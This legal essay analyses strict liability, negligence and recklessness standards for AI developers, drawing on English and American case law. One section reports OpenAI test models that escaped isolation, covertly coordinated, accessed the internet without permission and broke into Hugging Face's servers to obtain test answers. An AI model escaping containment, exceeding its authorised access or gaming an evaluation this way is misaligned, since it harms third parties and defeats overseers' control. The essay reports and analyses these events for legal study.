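Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks negligence does not go far enough. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), he argues that courts in negligence cases examine whether a company took enough precautions while carrying on an activity, not whether it should have done so at all. A model may develop dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such a case, Weil says in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". The company would have created the danger and profited from it, but its victims would bear the loss.

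In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a model state bill that would remove the need to prove fault. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in which American courts already place blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Claimants would also not have to prove a defect, a requirement that Future of Life Institute (2026) describes as a significant hurdle.

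The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Illinois's SB 3444 uses similar thresholds but to opposite effect. Suppose C's agent wiped the records of a whole hospital network and 100 patients died. SB 3444 could have protected C from liability to their families, whereas the model bill would require C to compensate them even though C had tested the agent carefully. One provision of the model bill does depend on foreseeability. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numerical values that allow others to run and alter the model) would be strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes over the next five years.

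US Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes it a strict liability proposal rather than a duty-of-care bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as meant to help injured people recover damages from developers.

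*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". He and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue for relying on existing liability laws, which mostly require negligence, although his statement to Congress, taken literally, could mean strict liability.

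Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that releasing a model can itself be negligent. A reasonable company might not release a model if it knows that the model may behave dangerously and that nobody understands why. He compares this with Lance v Wyeth, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In Bolton v Stone (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

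Courts refuse to second-guess some risky choices. A judge would be unlikely to let a jury decide whether a driver should have taken a shorter route, even though a longer drive exposes more pedestrians to danger. Ramakrishnan thinks this reflects a social acceptance of driving that does not extend to releasing a dangerous AI model. He found no case in which a developer had defended its model's dangerous misbehaviour by saying it was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. He warns that a company that admitted it could not reduce a grave danger but released the model anyway would risk punitive damages.

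This reply defeats Weil's argument in cases where the developer knew, or should have known, that a large unexplained risk remained. But C's victims would still lose a negligence claim, and Weil can reasonably ask why they should bear the loss instead of the company that sold the agent. Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore disagree mainly about C, and about how often catastrophes will be caused by developers like C rather than by developers that should have waited.

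Ramakrishnan argues for leaving C's victims without compensation largely because of AI's wider benefits. Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, although the company receives only part of the benefit it creates. Weil would solve this with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer receiving a general subsidy could still block a risky but useful function, keeping the money while avoiding the liability. The subsidy would have to be tied to particular functions, which a government would find hard to administer.

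The argument is persuasive for a free chatbot that answers medical questions, but less so for the coding agent. The hospital pays for the agent, so the developer already receives a good part of its value and can include the cost of accidents in the price. Strict liability limited to catastrophes would also affect ordinary medical advice much less than strict liability for every injury. Ramakrishnan objects that it would be hard to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous, because finding flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. The model bill partly avoids this problem by setting numerical thresholds for the harm, although a court would still have to decide whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe.

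### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can give a company too little reason to be careful about the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage under the more cautious release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one.

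Suppose the company has $500 billion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost it everything, so its expected loss is $5 billion (1 per cent of $500 billion) whichever release it chooses. The riskier release raises the expected damage to other people from $10 billion to $50 billion, but the company does not pay for the increase. If that release would bring in an extra $1 billion of profit, a company concerned only with money will choose it.

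Under negligence, the cautious release may improve the company's chances in court. Suppose a jury would find the company liable 60 per cent of the time after a cautious release and 90 per cent after a riskier one. Its expected losses would be $3 billion and $4.5 billion, so the cautious release would save it an expected $1.5 billion. That is more than the extra profit, so the company now has a reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could use this difference to argue for better testing and safeguards, whereas under strict liability they could not promise that good practice would protect it from ruin.

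The incentive is still small compared with the danger. If the riskier release were worth an extra $2 billion to the company, it would choose that release under negligence too, even though the expected damage to everyone else would be $40 billion greater. If the jury were equally likely to find the company liable for either release, negligence would give it no reason to prefer the cautious one.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limit more clearly. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm, and can reduce that risk by choosing one of three safety programmes. The table gives the developer's expected costs, including the programme and any damages. The last column gives these costs on the assumption that a court would treat the advanced programme as reasonable care.

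| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Company's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

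Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic programme. Under negligence, it does best with the advanced one, because spending an extra $40 million avoids an expected $50 million in damages. The comprehensive programme would be worth its price to society, since it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million, but the company would not choose it under either rule. Even if a court required the comprehensive programme, the company would save money by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and comprehensive programmes, but on these figures that is true only of the advanced one.

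Supporters of strict liability have ways to reduce the problem. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available after a disaster and give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a developer was running a much larger risk. The developer would pay for part of that risk while it was still solvent, but only if a smaller accident came before the disaster. These measures would narrow the advantage Ramakrishnan claims for negligence, and they could be combined with either rule. He accepts that negligence alone cannot control the largest risks and concludes that developers also need regulation before a disaster happens.

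## What counts as foreseeing a danger from an AI system

Developer A is an easy case because its engineers had watched the agent run destructive commands before the company sold it. Real developers usually have less specific knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list abilities their future models might acquire, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A prosecutor could read one to a jury as proof that the company foresaw the danger. The company would reply that it had foreseen a danger from AI models in general, but not the particular failure that caused the harm.

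If general awareness of danger is enough, nearly every leading developer has foreseen serious harm, and a court only has to decide whether taking the risk was unreasonable. Williams thought this was much the same as deciding whether someone was negligent, so the foresight requirement would protect hardly any of these companies. If a developer must have foreseen the specific failure, very few will be reckless under the Cunningham test, because engineers who can describe a failure exactly will usually fix it.

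### How specific the foresight must be

The English cases fall between these extremes. Under Cunningham, a defendant must foresee the kind of harm that occurs, but not how serious it will be. In R v Pembliton (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting outside a pub, missed them and broke a window. The jury found that he had meant to hit the people and not the window. The appeal judges quashed his conviction for malicious damage, though they indicated that recklessness about the window would have been enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that worried only about biological weapons has not foreseen that its model might break into a bank.

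The size of the risk matters much less. In R v Brady (2006), a man who had been drinking climbed onto a low railing above a nightclub dance floor, fell, and severely injured a dancer. His counsel argued that since R v G a jury had to be sure he had foreseen an "obvious and significant risk" of injury, a phrase Lord Bingham had used to explain why conscious risk-taking is blameworthy. The Court of Appeal refused to add those words to the test. A developer therefore cannot deny foresight by showing that it thought an accident unlikely. Under the American Model Penal Code that argument would often succeed, because the Code requires awareness of a "substantial" risk, and a framework that describes a possible danger without estimating its probability does not prove such awareness.

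The restated test in R v G concerns the risk that a result will follow from what the defendant is doing, so believing that some AI model will one day cause a disaster is different from realising that this release might. Most safety frameworks say that a future model could cross a danger threshold and that the company will test for it. A company that tests a model, finds it far below the threshold and sells it has considered the risk and ruled it out for that model. If the company skips the test, its framework becomes much more damaging to its defence, because the company knows that models of this kind may be dangerous and has no grounds for thinking that this one is safe.

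The table applies this reading to the coding agent.

| What the developer was aware of | Enough for Cunningham? |
|---|---|
| AI can cause serious harm | No, because this identifies no particular kind of harm |
| Coding agents sometimes destroy their users' data | Only if someone realised that the company's own agent might do so |
| Its own agent might destroy a customer's data | Yes |
| Its agent might erase a hospital's patient database during maintenance | Yes, but this is more than the test requires |

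B escapes liability under Cunningham only if nobody at B connected a general fact about coding agents with B's own product. A jury could believe that about a new kind of failure, but would find it much harder to believe once other companies' agents had publicly failed in the same way.

A legislature can avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying what the developer must foresee. The GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots and children, would make it an offence to offer a chatbot "with reckless disregard" for the fact that it "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in sexual conduct, according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. The bill specifies the harm and the victims, so a general fear that chatbots might be bad for people would not be enough. But the developer need only disregard the risk, not expect any particular child to come to harm,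 and a single worrying test conversation might be enough to prove that it knew of the risk.

### What OpenAI foresaw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models internally and had not released the one mainly responsible. The incident is therefore useful here as an example of foresight rather than of a product injuring a customer.

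OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. It ran the test in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with a narrow connection for installing software. The models got out by using previously unknown flaws, then searched for the answers to the test on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

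OpenAI had clearly considered this kind of danger before the test began. It was measuring the models' ability to break into computers, and it isolated them because they might otherwise reach computers they were not supposed to access. But those precautions show only what OpenAI thought might happen without them. Inferring from them that it foresaw an escape despite the isolation would repeat the mistake Davies criticised in Taylor J's remarks in Shimmen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the environment. If its staff believed nothing could get out, they had not foreseen the breach in the sense Cunningham requires, even if their belief was careless.

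That defence weakened in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents share information when they were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed. The agents regained internet access by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

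By the time the tests resumed, people at OpenAI had seen agents get around their restrictions and reach the internet. They also knew that the tests required these agents to break into computer systems. Anyone who put those facts together would have realised that the agents might attack someone else's computers. OpenAI says nobody did. It says staff did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. If a court accepted this, it could find OpenAI careless but not reckless under Cunningham. Under Caldwell, it would ask whether the danger was obvious, and whether anyone at OpenAI had considered it and wrongly ruled it out.

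OpenAI had another warning around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company described a separate incident, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If the people running the hacking tests knew about that escape before they resumed testing, they would find it hard to say they believed their tests were completely isolated.

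OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The summary comes close to admitting negligence, but both statements refer to hindsight, and OpenAI does not admit in either that anyone recognised the risk at the time. Whether one internal team's awareness counts as the company's is a separate question for the law on corporate knowledge.

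If a prosecutor proved foresight, OpenAI would have to justify continuing the tests. Measuring a model's hacking ability is valuable, and OpenAI turned off refusals because they would have distorted the result. This doesn't explain why it ran the tests without the automated monitors it already used on many of its training runs. Those monitors read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, and they would not have made the models any less capable. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that an easy precaution was available, provided that the monitors OpenAI had in early July were nearly as good as the ones it tested afterwards.

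### What developers can no longer claim

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it expected incidents like this one to become more common as models improved. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" and said that many other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. OpenAI can no longer plausibly say that it has never considered the possibility of a model escaping from a test and attacking another organisation.

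Its main competitors cannot either. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. More reports followed in September. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) lists attacks that Senator Josh Hawley cited at a Senate hearing on 30 September, including some on the US Commerce Department, the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says such incidents went from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks.

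To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show what a company knew when it started or continued the particular test, not what it knew when it told the public about an intrusion. The September reports do not necessarily describe new decisions to run a risk, because a company may have discovered an old intrusion while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that only the organisation where this first happened could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. A jury would believe that of a leading developer, whose staff follow such news closely. But the claim slightly overstates the Cunningham test, which requires actual awareness of the risk. Publicity is evidence of that awareness, but a small company might really have missed the reports.

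The incidents also put companies on notice of a particular kind of harm. After September, a developer can hardly deny foreseeing that an agent under test might break into someone else's computers. It could still deny foreseeing that a coding agent would delete a hospital's records during routine maintenance. Cunningham requires foresight of the particular kind of harm done, and an intrusion is different from a loss of data. A prosecutor might describe the danger more broadly, as agents ignoring the limits people set for them, to cover both accidents. But that description would be more useful in a negligence claim, where the patients need to show only that the general nature of their injury was foreseeable.

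Some people had recognised the danger before the breach became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted draft of a House bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The draft listed systems that evade monitoring or gain unauthorised access to sensitive resources. It is good evidence that an informed person could have foreseen the breach, but weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

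### Hacking offences and the Hawley-Murphy bill

Even clear foresight would probably not make a developer guilty of hacking under existing law. A person commits the main offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they cause a computer to do something, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind. But OpenAI intended its models to break into targets set up for the test, which it was entitled to attack, and there is no sign that it intended them to enter anyone else's systems.

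Other offences in the Act do use recklessness. Section 3 covers a person who is reckless about whether his act will impair a computer or the reliability of its data, and section 3ZA covers one who is reckless about causing serious damage, for example to human welfare. For both offences, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew his act was unauthorised. A company would probably escape conviction if it foresaw that its agent might damage a stranger's computer but nobody there knew that the agent was accessing one.

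The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a similar structure. It punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional unauthorised access. Under a Justice Department policy that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider charges under the present statute for these incidents. Kajunju thinks repeated incidents might make the next one "knowing". But a company can know what its agents are capable of without intending them to do it, so this argument fits an offence of recklessness much better.

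At the September hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. He is right about the conduct, but the substitution also adds a guilty mind that no actual employee had. Ohm accepted that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he proposed strict liability where a cyberattack by an AI agent causes death or serious physical injury.

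The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would amend the American hacking statute. Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make companies liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment". But by 葉's account, a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it. That is a negligence standard, which is much harsher than Cunningham. The account is less clear about operators. It could mean that they are liable only if they know their agent will cause damage, or that recklessness is enough. The second reading would fit Hawley's description better.

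The bill's provisions on developers require only general awareness. The developer has to know that its agent has an ability, not that an attack is coming, and every leading developer knows that its agents can hack because it measures how well they do it. Such a company could defend itself only by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. A developer like B, which had never considered whether its agent could break into other systems, would be in the same position, since it should have known. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and if so, they could be imprisoned without having foreseen any intrusion.

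### Residual risk

Like Shimmen, a developer that knows its safeguards are imperfect has foreseen the harm they fail to prevent. If its filters stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and users make a million attempts, the developer should expect about 10,000 to succeed. It cannot say that the next successful attempt was unforeseen because it did not know who would make it.

Whether releasing the model is reckless then depends on what those users can do with it. The release may be reasonable if most of the 10,000 obtain information they could have found in a library, but probably not if even one of them could cause an epidemic. A court would also consider what the model is useful for, whether a better filter was available, and whether the people in danger had any say. Hospital patients had no say in whether to use the coding agent, though they may have benefited from it.

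Under R v G, a court asks whether taking the risk was unreasonable "in the circumstances known to" the defendant, which complicates cases where a company has measured a risk badly. Suppose that D's careless tests had found a deletion in one session out of a million, when the true rate was one in a hundred. Over 10,000 sessions, D would have expected a 1 per cent chance of a single accident, but about 100 accidents would have happened. D could not argue that it had ruled the danger out, because it foresaw a risk. But a court applying R v G would probably judge D's decision by the tiny risk it knew about, so D's carelessness would still protect it from a finding of recklessness, though not from a negligence claim.

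OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July raises the same difficulty. Its security team had closed the route it found and may have believed that this solved the problem, or may have thought that a model that kept trying would probably find another way out. If the team thought the latter, OpenAI continued with a known residual risk and would have to defend its decision as reasonable. A good engineer who finds one such route usually suspects that there are others, but Cunningham requires proof that these engineers actually suspected it.

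### Wilful blindness and developer E

E's managers suspected that their agent might delete live data and chose not to find out. The Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler version of this in R v Parker (1977). After a bad evening, Parker tried a public telephone that did not work, slammed down the receiver and broke it. He said that in his temper he had not thought about the risk of damage. The court upheld his conviction, holding that a person is reckless if he acts while "closing his mind to the obvious fact" that there is some risk.

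That phrase does not cover B, whose managers never thought about the obvious danger. Two years later, in R v Stephenson, the Court of Appeal explained that the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, even if he then suppressed it. On this view Parker still knew, despite his temper, that telephones break. E is in a worse position than Parker, because an engineer had told its managers about the danger and they had time to think.

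E is therefore reckless under Cunningham, and wilful blindness matters only if an offence requires knowledge. The leading American definition comes from *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a French manufacturer's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the company was liable only if it knew it was encouraging infringement, but that wilful blindness counted as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court contrasted him with a reckless defendant, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk.

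E might not meet this definition. If its managers thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the agent could delete live data, they suspected the danger but did not think it highly probable. They also only declined to run a test, and the Supreme Court had criticised the lower court's standard for not requiring active efforts to avoid the truth. The case against E would be much stronger if the managers had cancelled a scheduled test, or had hired an outside assessor and hidden the engineer's warning from the assessor, as the fryer company hid the copying from its lawyer.

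English civil law has a slightly different version of wilful blindness. In *The Star Sea* (2001), an insurance dispute over a ship damaged by fire, Lord Scott said that a person has "blind-eye knowledge" if he suspects that the relevant facts exist and deliberately avoids confirming them. The suspicion must be firmly grounded and aimed at specific facts, so vague unease is not enough. If E's engineer had good reason for his warning, E satisfies this test more easily, because he identified the specific thing the agent might do. A company that published a general safety framework and then ran no tests would not satisfy it unless someone there also had a well-founded suspicion about the particular model. Wilful blindness therefore requires more specific awareness than recklessness does.

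Wilful blindness would also be of limited help to a prosecutor in a hacking case. Suppose E's managers strongly suspected that their agent was entering other companies' computers and refused to look at the logs. Their blindness might count as knowledge that the access was unauthorised, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that they intended the access.

### Obvious to whom, and when

The Caldwell test avoids most of these inquiries into what the defendant suspected, but the court must still decide whether the risk was obvious. Lord Diplock's ordinary prudent individual can probably see that a program with the power to delete files might delete the wrong ones, so B would be reckless under Caldwell. In June 2026, he would have found it much harder to foresee that a model taking a test on one company's isolated computers might break into another company's systems to find the answers.

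An ordinary-person standard works badly for technical dangers. It would excuse a specialist company for ignoring a risk that everyone in its field understood, which is close to the anomaly J. C. Smith found in Caldwell. It would also make liability depend on publicity, because a danger described in technical papers for two years might not be obvious to an ordinary person until newspapers reported it. The natural alternative is to ask what would have been obvious to a competent developer.

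English courts use a professional standard of this kind for gross negligence manslaughter, and they have limited it in a way that would help AI companies. In R v Rose (2017), an optometrist did not properly examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes. A proper examination would have revealed signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the jury should have judged the risk of death by what a reasonable optometrist would have known at the time, without the results of the examination she failed to carry out. The same court had said in R v Rudling (2016), a case about a family doctor, that an obvious risk is clear and unambiguous, not one that might become apparent only on further investigation.

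Applied to AI, this reasoning would distinguish dangers that are obvious without testing from those that only testing would reveal. B could not rely on Rose, because any competent engineer would have recognised the danger of deletion without a test. But suppose a model had an unexpected ability to design poisons, and the developer never ran the specialised evaluation needed to reveal it. That risk would not have been obvious, however careless it was to skip the evaluation. To hold that developer liable, a legislature would have to make the failure to test an offence in itself, or use a standard under which the developer is taken to know whatever proper testing would have shown.

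What is obvious also changes with time. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), two patients were paralysed after a hospital gave them a spinal anaesthetic in 1947. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew of this danger at the time, and a textbook warned of it in 1951. The patients lost. Lord Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." After 1951, a hospital that used the same method would have been negligent.

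For AI the equivalent change took a few months. After the breach, OpenAI developed a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It would be unfair to assume that a developer had those results in June. They were public by the end of August, so a developer that ran a similar test in October without such controls would need a good explanation. A court would have to establish what was known almost to the week, and expert witnesses might honestly disagree about when a new method had become reliable enough for general use.

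A competent developer also needs some time to read and apply what others publish. In Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (1968), where a worker had died of cancer after years of exposure to mineral oil, the judge said that an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than average may have to take more than average precautions. On that approach, a court would judge a small company by what was public in August and OpenAI by what its own staff had seen since late May.

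## How a court establishes what a company foresaw

The case against developer A assumes that the company foresaw whatever its engineers foresaw. A company has no mind of its own, so a court applying the Cunningham test must first decide whose awareness counts as the company's. Suppose a tester at A records that the coding agent deleted a live database during a trial. She sends the report to her manager, the head of product testing, who never opens it. The chief executive hears that testing is finished and approves the release without knowing of the danger. The tester foresaw the danger but had no say in the release. Suppose also that a statute makes it a crime to recklessly endanger patients by releasing unsafe software.

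### Directing minds and senior managers

The traditional English rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1972). A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the specially marked packs ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones at full price without telling the manager, Mr Clement. He failed to check the shelves but wrote "all special offers O.K." on his daily return. Magistrates fined Tesco after a customer was charged the full price. The offence required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if someone else was at fault and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The case therefore depended on whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own.

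The judges decided that it was not. Lord Reid explained that some people act as the company rather than merely work for it, so their guilty mind is the company's. They are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of the business. Subordinates who carry out orders do not count, even if they have some discretion. The prosecution had objected that a shopkeeper who ran his own store would be convicted where a supermarket chain would escape on the same facts.

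Under this rule, the tester is too junior for their knowledge to count as A's, and the head of testing probably is too. The chief executive's knowledge would normally count, but he foresaw nothing. Even a chief executive's knowledge may not count if the board has kept the final decision for itself. In SFO v Barclays (2018), the High Court held that the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for a fundraising deal, because the board had not given them full authority over it.

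Parliament has since widened the group. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run, or in actually running, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this provision with one that covers every criminal offence and, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), applies to conduct after 29 June 2026. In support of the change, the government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) factsheet argued, much as Tesco's prosecutors had, that small firms were easier to convict because one or two directors oversee everything they do.

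The head of testing might well be a senior manager, especially if A sells only one product. But section 250 attributes a senior manager's crime to the company, and she committed no crime, because she never read the report and foresaw nothing. The chief executive committed no crime either. The 2026 Act made more people's crimes count as the company's, but it did not let a prosecutor combine one person's knowledge with another's decision. A is therefore still not reckless under Cunningham.

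Small changes to the facts would reverse that result. If the head of testing had read the report and still certified the agent as safe, her recklessness could make A guilty even though the chief executive was innocent. If she had chosen not to open the report because she suspected what was in it, she would be in the same position as E's managers.

Horder (2025), in *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, criticised the reform before it became law. He thought that a senior manager's crimes are not truly the company's own, since the manager may be just another employee answering to the directors. He also pointed out that a company might commit a speeding offence because a senior manager was hurrying to close a deal, though this example has little bearing on A, whose supposed offence concerns its main product. His suggestion that companies might need a defence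 of reasonable precautions matters more. If A had a good system for reviewing tests and one senior manager defeated it by hiding a report, A would have a defence under Horder's approach but, as Hargreaves (2026) confirms in *Section 250*, it has none under the Act. Nobody yet knows how courts will distinguish senior from junior managers. Slaughter and May noted in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

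Attribution would be a problem under Caldwell too. A chief executive who gave no thought to whether the agent might destroy data would be reckless if the risk was obvious, and so would the company. But chief executives usually receive some assurance before a launch. A chief executive who considered the danger and concluded from the words "testing finished" that there was none would fall within the Caldwell gap and so would not be reckless. The gap could therefore protect large companies more often than it protected the individuals for whom Lord Diplock designed the test, because senior executives depend on what others tell them.

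### Adding up what employees know

American federal law starts from a wider rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). A company is criminally liable for an offence by any employee, however junior, if it was committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that at least one employee must still satisfy every element of the offence. Under this rule the tester's awareness counts, but she did not release the agent, so A might still avoid liability.

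Some courts have responded by combining what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports required by federal law. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, so if three of them each knew one part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that jurors would then be convicting it for poor internal communication. The appeal court held that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

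On this approach, A knew what the tester and the chief executive knew between them, namely that the agent could delete a live database and that hospitals were about to use it. A was therefore aware of the risk. But recklessness under the Model Penal Code also requires conscious disregard of the risk, and nobody at A decided to go ahead despite it.

Nyquist and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, argue that courts have generally refused to combine several employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty intention. They note that the Bank of New England decision did not need to do so, because one head teller knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and deliberately did not report one of them because he was "a good customer". They are right, but the court also accepted another route to conviction. The jury could find that the bank had shown "flagrant indifference" to its obligations when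 staff who found the withdrawals suspicious did not ask whether to report them. The trial judge had told jurors to consider what the bank did to inform its staff, check their compliance and respond to the information it received. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against A if it had no rule requiring someone to read a failed test before a launch. This argument is closer to Caldwell than to Cunningham because it concerns how the company behaved, not what any one person foresaw.

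Other courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit ruled out collective knowledge under the False Claims Act in a case about a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while working for companies with an interest in the advice. The decision is especially relevant because the Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as a form of knowledge. In a passage that Nyquist and colleagues quote, the judges objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who might never have been in contact, a description that fits the tester and the chief executive well.

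The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric shows how cautious trial judges can be about combining employees' knowledge. In 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of wilful safety violations and obstruction, according to *PG&E Convicted of Obstruction and Multiple Violations*, a notice from the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Before the trial, the judge had allowed charges based on what employees collectively knew and disregarded. At trial, he told the jurors that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Nyquist and colleagues add that in the older cases behind the collective theory, the company had ignored a specific legal duty. If a statute required A to review every failed safety test before a release, prosecutors would therefore have a better chance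 of relying on its employees' combined knowledge.

US prosecutors may not try to prove what a company foresaw by combining what different employees knew. In December 2025 senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual. The head of the department's Criminal Division said he did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he accepted that there might be exceptions. One could be a company that deliberately keeps its staff from sharing information. Courts are reluctant to let a company protect itself in that way, and the managers who arranged it would probably have suspected what the information would show.

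### When only a machine noticed

Suppose instead that no tester saw the deletion. An automated evaluation system ran the agent through thousands of simulated sessions overnight, recorded that it had deleted a database, and displayed a warning that nobody saw. No director or senior manager knew. The collective-knowledge doctrine does not establish knowledge either, because it adds up what employees know, and software is not an employee. Under both the English and the American rules, A is in the same position as B, even though the evidence was on A's own servers.

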